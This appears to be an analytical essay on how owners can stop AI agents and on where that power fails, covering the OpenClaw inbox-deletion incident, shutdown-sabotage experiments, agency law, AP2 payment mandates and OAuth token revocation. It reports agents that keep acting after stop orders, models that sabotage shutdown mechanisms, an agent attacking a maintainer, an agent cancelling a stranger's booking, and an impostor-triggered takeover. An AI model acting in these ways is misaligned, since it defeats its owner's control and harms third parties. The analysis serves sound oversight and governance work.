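# The owner's power to stop an AI agent, and its limits

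## What it means for an owner to stop an agent

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as making payments, sending messages or placing orders, without a person approving each one. Its owner is the person or organisation it acts for, known in law as the "principal". Its mandate is the authority the owner grants it, with limits on purpose, amount and time. If an agent goes wrong, the usual safeguard is that the owner can stop it, but "stop" can refer to several acts that end different things.

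In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home and writing to it from her phone. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, so she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post reproduced in Willison (2026). The real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces the older parts of a session with a shorter version because the session has outgrown the amount of text the model can take in at once. Yue's instruction was lost, and the agent began clearing out her mail. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She ran to the Mac mini.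 According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

Nearly all of this rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real. It is also unclear how many emails were lost. Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* quotes a message from the agent saying it had trashed or archived "hundreds of emails", but a language model's account of its own actions is weak evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists the case as an attempted deletion. The reason her messages failed is easier to establish, because it was in the code.

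OpenClaw had an emergency stop that worked from a phone. The program aborted the run if a message consisted of exactly the command /stop or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. Capitalization didn't matter, but any extra word prevented a match. Two of Yue's orders began with "stop" but contained other words, and "Do not do that" contained none of the six, so none of the three matched. The old list appears in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, which added "stop openclaw" and similar phrases within days of the incident. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) also include an exact "do not do that" among the additions. Any other message is treated as conversation. Under the current rules in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, conversation reaches the model either at its next pause or after the run ends, depending on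 a setting. It isn't clear which happened to Yue's messages, so the model may have kept going because it didn't receive them in time, not because it disregarded them.

### Five acts of stopping

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes a language model from the program around it. The model only produces text, such as a request to delete an email. The program holds the key to the mail account and carries out the deletion. An owner can therefore direct a stop at the model, at the program, or at the outside services that the program uses. Yue tried to stop the model first and then the program.

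For example, a shopkeeper might have an agent that buys stock on an online marketplace. Its mandate lasts 30 days and lets it spend up to 5,000 dollars. It holds a payment token and a marketplace login, which are credentials (keys, tokens or passwords that make a service accept its requests). It has 40 open bids. It has also put two helper agents to work, which creates a delegation chain, a line of authority from the shopkeeper through the buying agent to the helpers. The shopkeeper now wants to stop all of it.

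The owner can tell the agent to stop. This ends only what the model stops doing in response, and the message itself leaves the program, the bids, the mandate and the credentials unchanged. With a cooperative model it may be the most thorough of the five acts, since the agent could withdraw the bids and call off the helpers itself, but nothing forces the agent to comply. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs for certain models, even under explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Perez adds that such test scenarios are stylised. They show that this behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

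Ending the agent's process, by contrast, does not depend on the model's compliance. Typing /stop belongs in this category because the program acts on it directly, even though it looks like a message to the model. Ending the process does not stop an action under way, meaning something the agent has already set in motion that can still take effect after the agent has stopped. The shopkeeper's 40 bids, for example, are on the marketplace's computers and can win that night even if her own machine is switched off. If the bids average 125 dollars, they add up to the whole 5,000.

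Whether the helper agents keep running after a stop depends on the software. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing /stop in the chat cancels the helpers and clears the queue of waiting work, but the owner must separately kill any commands that the agent deliberately started in the background. Killing the whole program is less final than typing /stop, because after a restart OpenClaw resumes the helpers that the shutdown interrupted, provided the owner's authorisation still holds. It does not resume helpers that were cancelled by an explicit stop. Scheduled tasks can also run after an interruption. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, noted in February that Anthropic's Cowork skipped a task that came due while the computer was asleep and ran it once the computer woke.

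Her third option is to cancel the agent's open orders and tasks, either one at a time or all at once with a single cancel-all command. This withdraws bids that are still open but doesn't affect bids that have already won. The agent also keeps running and could place 40 new bids a minute later. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has separate keys for clearing waiting requests and stopping everything. When follow-up requests are waiting, Escape clears them while the current operation continues, and Ctrl+C stops everything.

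Revoking the mandate works on authority. The shopkeeper declares that the agent no longer acts for her, and from then on it has no permission from her to buy anything. On its own the declaration changes nothing in any computer. The process runs, the token still pays, and a seller who hasn't heard of the revocation has no reason to refuse the sale. (A payment mandate registered with a bank can be different, if the bank also blocks the payments.)

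Last, she can withdraw the agent's credentials by cancelling the payment token and changing the marketplace password. People also call this revocation, so it is easy to confuse with revoking the mandate, but here the services refuse the agent's requests, whatever the model produces and whether or not anyone can reach the machine it runs on. Yue could probably have cut off the agent's access to her mail account from her phone. The process keeps running with any other keys it holds, its helpers keep their own keys, and the 40 bids remain in place because the marketplace accepted them while the login was good. If the shopkeeper changes the password before the agent has withdrawn its bids, she has to cancel them herself, because the agent can no longer log in.

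### Being able to stop an agent and being entitled to

An owner may be able to perform any of the five acts. Halt authority is the recognised right to order an agent stopped, and a person can have either the right or the ability without the other. Yue had complete halt authority over her own agent, but for some minutes she could not stop it in practice because she didn't find the words that would have triggered the stop. Perez describes the reverse case, in which a stranger with no right to stop an agent changed his display name to match its owner's and told it to shut down. The agent complied, deleting its files and handing over its administrative privileges.

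Laws often require a means of stopping a system without saying who has the authority to use it. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems have a "stop" button or something similar, but Perez points out that it doesn't specify who may order the stop or on what evidence. With an escalator, by contrast, anyone present is both able and allowed to press the red button, though this doesn't guarantee that anyone will. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and lay caught in the steps while riders passed for more than twenty minutes. Nobody pressed the button until a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

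Perez also tried to measure how often the technical means or the authority to stop a system is missing. He had two language models classify some 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI did harm, and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80%, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the gap for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, meaning that someone could have intervened but nobody clearly had the authority. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly technical. The database covers AI of every kind and only incidents that somebody reported, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to agents in ordinary use. The difference between technical and legal or institutional gaps seems more informative, and it suggests that with agents the first thing to check is whether the stop works.

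Agent software tends to give the owner authority over the agent. According to its command reference, OpenClaw accepts commands only from senders on an approved list, and it silently ignores a message from anyone else that consists only of a command. A seller who is being pestered by the shopkeeper's agent, and who isn't on that list, therefore can't stop it by sending /stop.

### The sufficiency argument

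The case for letting only the owner stop an agent is reasonable. The owner chose the agent, set its limits, sees its results and bears the consequences of many of its mistakes, so the owner seems the natural person to decide when it should stop. The claim that harmful agents will be stopped in time if only their owners can stop them depends on four premises.

1. Reach: the owner's stop ends the agent's further effects.
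2. Notice: the owner learns of the harm, and can act, while stopping still prevents much of it.
3. Control: the true owner can use the stop and an impostor cannot.
4. Will: the owner stops the agent whenever running on does more harm than good, counting everyone.

When an agent starts doing more harm than good, its owner will stop it in time if four conditions hold: the owner finds out early enough to matter, has a working stop, and wants to use it, and the stop ends what the agent is doing. "In time" means early enough to prevent much of the damage, but not all of it, because stopping the agent doesn't undo harm done before the owner noticed.

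When nobody else can stop the agent, all four premises are necessary. Removing one while keeping the other three shows this.

Yue's case is almost purely a failure of reach. She noticed the problem within minutes, no impostor was involved, and she badly wanted the agent to stop, but her stop messages had no effect on what it was doing. The shopkeeper would be in the same position if she killed the process and the 40 bids still won.

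Take away notice and a perfect stop is useless. Suppose the shopkeeper is asleep while the agent spends its 5,000 dollars on goods that nobody will buy. In the morning every one of her controls works, and there is nothing left for them to prevent. The words "and can act" matter too, since an alert that she reads on a plane, with no way to respond, is no better than silence. Owners may also just not be looking. In the same month as Yue's trouble, an agent apparently running on OpenClaw published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, after he turned down its code. Willison thought it unclear whether the owner was paying any attention, though the owner did later get in touch with Shambaugh. (Some observers doubted that the agent had acted on its own.)

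Control requires that the owner can stop the agent and that impostors can't. The first requirement is plainly necessary, since an owner who has lost the password can't stop anything. The second is less obvious, because an impostor might stop a harmful agent, but it matters partly because impostors will also stop useful ones, as when a rival bidder halts the shopkeeper's agent an hour before the auctions close. More seriously, a system that accepts an impostor's order to stop will probably also accept an impostor's order to start again or to lock out the real owner. The stranger with the borrowed display name, for example, gained administrative privileges.

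The premise Will carries the most moral weight, mainly because of the phrase "counting everyone". A weaker premise, that owners stop agents that are bad for their owners, would be much easier to believe, but it would only support a conclusion about harm to owners. In August 2026 Willison recorded an OpenClaw agent that had found a gym-booking website in Australia with no check on who could cancel a reservation. The agent tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved its owner from fourth place to third. A purely self-interested owner in that position has no reason to stop the agent, however good the controls. Likewise, if the shopkeeper's agent wins auctions by filing false complaints against other bidders, she gets cheaper stock, and the agent can go on until its 30 days or its 5,000 dollars run out.

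A premise can also hold most of the time but not always. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four holds 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four hold together in 0.9⁴ of cases, or about 66%. If the failures never coincide, the figure falls to 60%, and if they always coincide, it rises to 90%. Some overlap is likely. Krebs on Security (2026) reported a warning from the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. An outsider who gets into a misconfigured page can read the agent's credentials and pose as the owner, and can also filter or rewrite the messages the real owner sees, so control and notice fail together.

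## Revoking the mandate in law and in payment systems

Revoking a mandate can change who has to pay for what the agent does next, even though the agent's software keeps running. The law of agency determines whether the owner owes the seller anything, while payment rules determine whether the money moves, and the results can differ.

### Ending authority at will

The law of agency deals with people who act for others, such as a buyer who purchases stock for a shop. American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under the Restatement, a principal (the person being represented) can end an agent's actual authority at any time by telling the agent, whatever they agreed beforehand. Actual authority is the authority the principal has given the agent. If a shopkeeper hired a buyer and promised to keep him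 for a year, she could still end his authority in the second month. She might owe him damages for breaking the contract, but he would have no right to go on buying in her name. Agency rests on the principal's continuing consent, and courts are reluctant to force a representative on someone who no longer wants one.

The main exception is a power given as security. Suppose a lender pays for the shopkeeper's stock, and she authorises the lender to sell it if she doesn't repay. That authority exists to protect the lender, so she can't withdraw it at will while she owes the money. An agent's interest in earning a fee or commission isn't enough to create such a power, so the exception would rarely cover a shopping agent that a software company supplies for a subscription. It could cover an agent that a lender runs to collect repayments from the shop's account.

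German law is similar. Under section 168 of the German Civil Code, an agent's authority ends when the underlying legal relationship, such as an employment contract, ends. The principal can revoke the authority earlier unless that relationship implies otherwise, and can declare the revocation to either the agent or the third party the agent deals with.

### Authority that outlasts its revocation

An owner can still be bound by what an agent does after its actual authority ends. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, apparent authority survives revocation and ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably hold that belief. The same rule can bind an owner whose incapacity ended the agent's actual authority.

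The usual justification is that the principal created the appearance and can correct it more easily than each seller can investigate it. This is convincing for a human buyer with a dozen regular suppliers, because the shopkeeper could phone them all in an afternoon. It is weaker for software that deals with hundreds of strangers, because the owner may not have a list of the people she needs to tell. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that for such an agent "conventional notice cannot keep pace", which leaves the principal exposed until the notice arrives.

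Sections 170 to 173 of the German Civil Code make the form of notice depend on how the third party learned of the authority. If the shopkeeper told a seller directly that an agent could buy for her, the authority continues towards that seller until she tells him it has ended. If she notified people that she had appointed an agent, or announced it publicly, she has to revoke the notice in the same way. If she gave the agent a written certificate and the agent showed it to the seller, the authority continues until the agent returns the certificate or she has it declared void. None of these rules protects a seller who knew, or should have known, that the authority had ended.

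A signed digital mandate resembles the certificate, since the agent carries it and shows it to sellers. Handing back the certificate works because there is only one original, but an agent can return a file and keep a copy. The useful part of the German rule here is therefore the declaration that the certificate is void, which would have to be published where sellers look. An expiry date on the mandate also offers some protection, because a seller can't reasonably rely on a mandate that has visibly expired.

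### Why software fits these rules badly

In most legal systems an AI agent is not a legal agent. It isn't a person, so it can't agree to act for someone, owe duties or pay damages. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and German law requires an agent to have at least limited legal capacity. Courts can apply the agency rules to software only by analogy.

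Revocation is often less useful to the owner if the law treats the program as a tool, because its bid may then count as the owner's own statement and a court may never consider whether it had authority. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 recognises contracts made through "electronic agents", provided the law attributes the program's action to the person it would bind. Blycha and colleagues also cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case concerned what a chatbot told a customer, not a revoked mandate, but it suggests that an owner gains little by blaming the software.

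The analogy is also awkward on notice. Under the Restatement, revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. A human buyer knows when the shopkeeper has dismissed him, but a program has no obvious equivalent of this knowledge. Between owner and supplier, revocation of a program's authority probably takes effect when the owner uses the channel they agreed on. But the seller's position depends on what the seller knew.

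The seller also has fewer people to claim compensation from when the agent is software. A human agent who keeps buying after being dismissed may have to compensate the seller for acting as if he still had authority. Software can't pay compensation, so the seller can claim only from the owner and possibly the company that supplied the agent.

### A bid accepted at 12:05

Suppose the shopkeeper revokes her agent's mandate at noon. She tells the agent and its supplier, but she doesn't contact any sellers or withdraw any bids. At 12:05 a seller who doesn't know about the revocation accepts a bid of 125 dollars. Whether the shopkeeper has to pay depends first on when the agent placed the bid.

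If the bid went in that morning, she almost certainly has to pay. The agent had actual authority when it bid, and revoking that authority later doesn't undo the bid, so the seller doesn't need to rely on apparent authority. The bid remains her offer until she withdraws it, and a withdrawal normally takes effect only when it reaches the seller. Telling the seller at 12:01 that the agent no longer worked for her might not help, because the seller could fairly take that to apply only to future bids. In Germany she might be unable to withdraw at all, since an offer there generally binds the person who makes it unless they have excluded this. Marketplaces also often restrict withdrawals in their terms.

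If the agent placed the bid at 12:03, after the revocation, the seller has to rely on the doctrine of apparent authority. He has a good claim if he had bought and sold through this agent for weeks, or had seen a signed mandate with three weeks left to run. The doctrine fits less well if the agent used the shopkeeper's own login and the seller believed he was dealing with her directly. In that case, it is simpler to reach the same result by treating the software as her tool, because she supplied the login and left it working. She would have a much better defence against the 12:03 bid if the seller had received notice of the revocation at 12:01.

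If the owner told only the marketplace, the marketplace's terms of use would probably determine whether it receives such notices on the sellers' behalf.

So the shopkeeper most likely owes 125 dollars in either version. If all 40 of her morning bids won, she would owe 5,000 dollars, even though she revoked the mandate before any seller accepted. Revoking the mandate alone therefore does not satisfy the premise of reach for actions already under way.

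### What a payment mandate in AP2 contains

A payment system could in principle handle revocation better than the general law, because every purchase passes through a few companies that could all check whether the mandate is still valid. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol for purchases by AI agents. It uses signed digital files, also called mandates, as proof of what the owner authorised.

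AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, and a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. If the owner is present, she approves the closed mandates herself. If she is away, the process runs as follows.

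1. The agent drafts open mandates, and a "trusted surface" shows them to the owner. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code, without a language model.
2. The owner approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them with her key. In an alternative arrangement, the company that supplies the agent signs with its own key once she has approved.
3. The agent finds something to buy, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price.
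4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. It uses its own key, which the open mandates identify, so a thief who copied only the mandates couldn't use them.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token covers this purchase.

An owner can limit the merchants, the items, the price of a purchase, the total budget, the payment card, the dates and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. If a company checking the mandate doesn't recognise one of these limits, it must treat the check as failed. In the documentation's example, an agent buys a pair of sneakers for 199 dollars under a ceiling of 200, using open mandates that expire an hour after signing.

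AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, but the format also allows mandates with no expiry date.

### Expiry without revocation

Version 0.2 of AP2 defines no way to revoke a mandate. The checks it lists for the companies involved cover the signatures, the links between the documents and the owner's limits, but not whether the owner has since withdrawn the mandate. It also has no error code for a revoked mandate. The general error codes cover a credential that fails verification, a limit that nobody could verify, a mandate that doesn't permit the action and a seller that doesn't accept mandates.

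AP2 leaves the management of active mandates to the shopping agent, which "SHOULD provide a mechanism" for it. An owner whose agent has gone wrong may therefore have to revoke the mandate inside that agent's own application. Yet the same documentation classes every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads hijacks its behaviour. Revocation could still work if a part of the application that runs on ordinary code deleted the mandate or refused to sign with the agent's key, which would stop new purchases. But if somebody had copied both the mandate and the key, deleting the original would not stop them from using the copies, and AP2 has no standard message for warning merchants.

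Developers could add revocation themselves. AP2 accepts extra fields from the credential format it builds on, and that format has an optional field that can point to a list of revoked credentials. AP2 also relies on a separate draft for checking chains of signatures, so a revocation requirement could be added there. Credential providers and payment processors may already invalidate tokens to prevent double spending. An owner can't count on any given merchant to have used these mechanisms for revocation.

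Short expiry is a reasonable substitute for revocation, up to a point. If the shopkeeper signs a one-hour mandate at 11:30 and changes her mind at noon, the agent can use it for at most another half hour. A 30-day mandate signed that morning would stay valid for almost the full 30 days, but replacing it with one-hour mandates would mean approving 720 of them, which defeats the purpose of delegating. She could also have many mandates to track down. In the current version, a checkout mandate that lists particular items covers only one purchase, so 40 intended purchases could mean 40 mandates.

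The gap extends beyond Google's design. Schrock (2026), in *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts*, observes that signed authorisations for agents "are being defined faster than the means to retract them". Schrock has a commercial interest in this claim, since his company, EMILIA Protocol, promotes a signed revocation statement that a seller can verify offline, but AP2 supports it. Offline verification still doesn't solve the problem of getting the statement to the seller.

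The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, is working on further standards that build on AP2 and on Verifiable Intent, a comparable design from Mastercard. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists revocation as one of the aims for agents that sign in to accounts. The description of the separate work on commerce includes "user-controlled boundaries" and verifiable authorisation but does not mention revocation.

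### Agent tokens on the card networks

Card networks control the payment credential itself, which AP2 only describes. They replace a card number with a token, a substitute number that the network can restrict or switch off without cancelling the card. Visa issues agent-specific tokens and provides commands for managing them over their lifetime. The consumer approves a purchase instruction, and Visa checks the agent's signature when the agent collects the payment credentials. An unregistered program that claims to act for the shopkeeper should therefore fail at that stage.

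Visa's system also includes a command for cancelling a purchase instruction. According to a guide hosted by Bank of America, the agent sends this command "when the customer chooses to not make the purchase". Visa requires the command to include the verified identity, the method, result and time of the verification, and details of the device. These requirements should make it harder for an outsider to cancel somebody's purchases. They don't help a customer whose agent is ignoring her, and Visa's introductory guide describes no separate way for a consumer to revoke an instruction.

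Going through the bank may be a better way to stop the agent's payments. Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management* gives the example of a cardholder who reports a lost phone, after which the tokens on that phone can be suspended to prevent further transactions. Mastercard's *Manage Tokens* describes a consumer who deletes a stored card, after which the token is deleted too. Both examples concern tokens in general. The same processes could plausibly stop an agent's token, but neither example shows how quickly, or whether the customer could pick out the agent's token among the others on her card.

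Suspending a token withdraws a credential, which can stop the next payment even if no seller has heard about the revocation. It doesn't cancel the shopkeeper's contracts. If her bid wins and the token then fails, she still owes the seller 125 dollars.

### When a payer can still stop the money

Payment law gives people some rights to stop a payment, although lawmakers wrote most of these rules for standing arrangements such as rent and subscriptions. In the United States, Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, lets a consumer stop a preauthorised transfer by telling the bank at least three business days before the scheduled date. She can do this orally, but the bank may ask for written confirmation within 14 days. Once she tells the bank that the payee's authorisation is no longer valid, the bank must block that payee's future debits and can't wait for the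 payee to stop sending them.

That right is of little use to the shopkeeper, because Regulation E protects accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, and hers is a business account. A consumer with a shopping agent would often be no better off. The right covers only "preauthorised" transfers, meaning those that recur at substantially regular intervals, whereas an agent buys when it finds something. It also requires three business days' notice, which is far too long to stop a purchase at 12:05.

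A less familiar but more relevant part of Regulation E covers a consumer who gives someone her card or access code. Transfers by that person don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. This works much like apparent authority, except that she only has to notify the bank. But the rule refers to a "person", and it isn't settled how it applies to software.

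The EU's second Payment Services Directive gives payers a broader right of withdrawal. They can withdraw consent to a payment until it becomes irrevocable, which happens at different points for different types of payment. They can also withdraw consent to a series of payments, after which any later payment in the series counts as unauthorised.

| Payment | Last point at which the payer can stop it alone |
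|---|---|
| Recurring transfer from a US consumer account | Three business days before the scheduled date |
| EU bank transfer that the payer orders directly | Before her bank receives the order |
| EU bank transfer set for a later date | End of the business day before that date |
| EU direct debit | End of the business day before the debit |
| EU card payment, or other payment made through the seller | Before she gives the seller her consent |

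For an agent that pays by card, the last row matters most. The directive doesn't discuss AI agents, but the natural reading is that consent reaches the seller when the agent submits the payment, which may be a fraction of a second after it decides to buy. Withdrawing consent to the whole series is more promising, because it covers purchases the agent hasn't made yet and the owner only has to use the procedure she agreed with her bank. Businesses can contract out of these rules, so the shopkeeper would need to check whether her bank's terms have removed them.

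None of these rights determines whether the owner owes the seller. If she stops a payment due under a valid contract, she has broken the contract. A payment may also go through when no contract existed, and she then has to recover the money.

### Proposals for a right to revoke

Some proposals would legally require that users be able to revoke an agent's authority. The European Law Institute, a body of lawyers and academics that drafts model legislation, has published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. The rules would generally attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it, and they would require suppliers to let the consumer switch it off, since it would be harsh to hold consumers to contracts made by a machine they couldn't stop. But the rules are only a model for legislators, and they wouldn't cover the shopkeeper, who isn't acting as a consumer. Sellers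 also wouldn't know from the switch-off alone that the assistant's authority had ended.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, start from a different conflict, in which the owner wants to use an agent on a platform that wants to keep it out. They define a delegation right as an account holder's "revocable, identity-preserving, scope-limited, and mode-specific authority" to have an automated proxy use her existing account privileges. The agent gets no privileges that she lacks, and she must be able to end its access.

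In Zhang and Xu's economic model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before they bargain over the gains. If the platform can ban agents at will, the user and the provider invest too little, because the platform could later shut them out or demand a share. If users have an unconditional right to delegate, providers invest too little in safety, because other people bear part of the harm. Zhang and Xu prefer to give protected access to agents that meet a verifiable standard, including revocability, and to let the platform refuse the rest. Their simulations only illustrate the model and aren't estimates from real disputes. The incentive is still sensible, because a provider that made revocation slow or unreliable would risk losing access to the platform, which should worry it more than one dissatisfied owner would.

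The most ambitious proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture described by Blycha and colleagues, involves sellers directly. A public registry would tie each agent to a legally responsible person, and software on both sides of a deal would check the agent's authority before the deal goes through. A "legal kill switch" would end that authority, invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of the agent's helpers, and send the revocation to the sellers' systems, which would then refuse the agent. The system would also record when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, so that everyone could see how long the agent kept running without authority.

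In the example, a seller's system that received the revocation at 12:01 would reject the agent's bid at 12:03. A system that had not received it could keep accepting bids until the agent's credential expired. The parties could agree by contract to treat the recorded revocation as notice and decide in advance who bears any loss from bids accepted after it. Blycha and colleagues accept that legislation would be needed to make the registry entry count as notice to sellers outside such a contract.

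The proposal is detailed, but it leaves the technical specification of its protocols to future work, and it can't protect anyone until sellers adopt compatible software. It also cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's point that stopping an agent can itself be harmful when the stakes are high, and would let the owner narrow the agent's authority instead. The morning's 40 bids would need their own provision. Under the proposal, the document that revokes the agent's authority also determines the legal status of the agent's earlier actions. The shopkeeper and the sellers could therefore agree in advance that a revocation at noon cancels every bid not yet accepted.

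## Withdrawing credentials, including those passed to other agents

Withdrawing a credential works only if each service that accepts it checks whether it is still valid, and many services don't.

### How a service accepts a request

Many online services use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets software access someone's account with a token instead of a password. The service that issues the tokens (the issuer) can be separate from the services that accept them. If the shopkeeper's marketplace used OAuth, her agent's bids would work as follows.

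1. The shopkeeper signs in with the issuer and approves the agent's access to her marketplace account.
2. The issuer gives the agent's software an access token, which usually lasts minutes or hours. It often adds a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens.
3. The software attaches the access token to each request, such as a bid.
4. The marketplace checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the action.
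5. If the token passes, the marketplace places the bid. When the token expires, the software uses the refresh token to get another, normally without involving the shopkeeper.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way to revoke a token. The agent's software sends the token to the issuer, which confirms that the token was issued to that software and then invalidates it.

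The software sends this request, not the owner. If the agent's application has frozen or someone has hijacked it, the shopkeeper needs another route, such as a page where the issuer lists the applications she has approved. The standard allows for other ways for owners to withdraw their approval but doesn't define them.

It also matters which token the software revokes. The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. Revoking a refresh token should also cancel the related access tokens, if the issuer supports this. Revoking only an access token may leave the refresh token working, and the software can then immediately fetch a new access token. The issuer's reply may not reveal a mistake, because the issuer returns the same success code for an invalid token as for one it has just revoked.

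### Asking the issuer or checking the token alone

The issuer can update its own records almost immediately. Whether the marketplace detects the change depends on how it performs the check in step 4.

Some tokens are only reference numbers, so the marketplace has to check with the issuer what they permit. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard query for this. The marketplace sends the token, and the issuer replies whether it is active. A revoked token is inactive, so the marketplace refuses the bid. To reduce traffic, the marketplace may reuse an earlier reply for a while, but it will then keep accepting a token the owner has since revoked until it checks again. Services that handle sensitive requests can check every time instead.

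Other tokens are self-contained. They carry an expiry time, a list of permissions and the issuer's signature, so the marketplace can check them without contacting anyone. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but the marketplace can't detect that a token has been revoked. Microsoft's sign-in system for organisations, Entra ID, uses tokens of this type. According to ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), after an administrator disables a user's account and revokes the refresh tokens, an access token already issued may still work for up to 90 minutes.

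### Sending word of a revocation

Issuers can narrow this gap by notifying services directly. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard messages for this, including one for when a session has ended and one for when a credential has changed, such as by a password reset.

Microsoft uses a system based on this standard. When an administrator revokes a user's refresh tokens, Entra ID notifies services such as Exchange Online, which handles email. The next time the user's software presents an access token, Exchange rejects it and sends the software back to Entra ID, which asks the user to sign in again. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes.

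ERNW, a security firm, measured mostly shorter delays. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected tokens within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. These figures are rough, since ERNW tested each combination of service and event only three times.

The bigger problem is that few services support the notices. Of 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens ERNW could inspect, only 33 did. Even with those 33, the software that requests a token decides whether to ask for one that responds to the notices, and Microsoft's own applications regularly asked for the ordinary type. Outside companies have no public way to connect their services to the system, so a marketplace couldn't simply join it. An owner who relies on such notices needs to know that every service the agent uses will receive and act on them.

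### How many purchases get through

Suppose the agent makes two purchases a minute with a self-checked token that lasts 60 minutes, and the shopkeeper revokes the token at a random moment. The token has 30 minutes left on average, so the agent can make 60 more purchases on average, or 120 at worst, if it was just issued. In general, the worst case is the number of purchases the agent makes per minute multiplied by the token's lifetime in minutes, and the average is half that.

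| How the marketplace checks the token | Further purchases, average | Further purchases, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer every time | about 0 | about 0 |
| Asks the issuer and reuses the answer for 1 minute | 1 | 2 |
| Checks a 5-minute token by itself | 5 | 10 |
| Checks a 60-minute token by itself | 60 | 120 |

These figures apply only if the issuer has also stopped renewing the token. Otherwise, the purchases continue until the mandate or the money runs out.

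At $125 per purchase, the agent spends $250 a minute and would use up a full $5,000 budget in 20 minutes. If the shopkeeper revokes a 60-minute token at a random moment, it has at least 20 minutes left two-thirds of the time. In those cases, revocation might not save any of the money. With a 5-minute token, she would lose at most $1,250 after revoking it.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, uses the same worst-case formula and argues that fast agents should have tokens that expire after a set number of operations. In one simulation, an agent performing 100 operations per time step carried out 6,000 operations after revocation with a token that lasted 60 steps, but only 50 with a token limited to 50 operations. Since the agent worked at a constant speed, this result mainly confirms the arithmetic. In a simulation of slower agents in a delegation chain, the operation limit did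 no better than the time limit, allowing about 32 unauthorised operations compared with 30.

For the shopkeeper, a token good for ten purchases has the same worst case as the 5-minute token unless the agent speeds up. If it reaches 20 purchases a minute, the 5-minute token allows 100 purchases, while the ten-purchase token still allows ten. Somebody has to count the purchases, though, and if the agent uses one token at several marketplaces, the marketplaces would need a shared counter. Parakhin also acknowledges that limiting the number of operations doesn't limit how harmful each one is.

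### The cost of short lifetimes

An agent using 5-minute tokens has to renew them 288 times a day, compared with 24 times for 60-minute tokens. Each renewal adds work for the issuer and can fail. If the issuer went offline for ten minutes, every agent with 5-minute tokens would stop, while most with 60-minute tokens would keep running.

Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". It instead extended token lifetimes to up to 28 hours for software that responds to revocation notices. ERNW found these extended lifetimes at only seven of the 33 supporting resources, but a missed notice matters far more there, because an agent making two purchases a minute could make up to 3,360 in 28 hours.

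Some renewals also require the owner's approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a token can expire in the middle of a task, and that frequent requests for approval tire people into granting broad, lasting permission. Automatic renewal avoids both problems, but then a token's short lifetime only makes a revocation take effect sooner once somebody has made it. It doesn't stop an agent whose owner hasn't noticed a problem.

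### Credentials an owner can't take back

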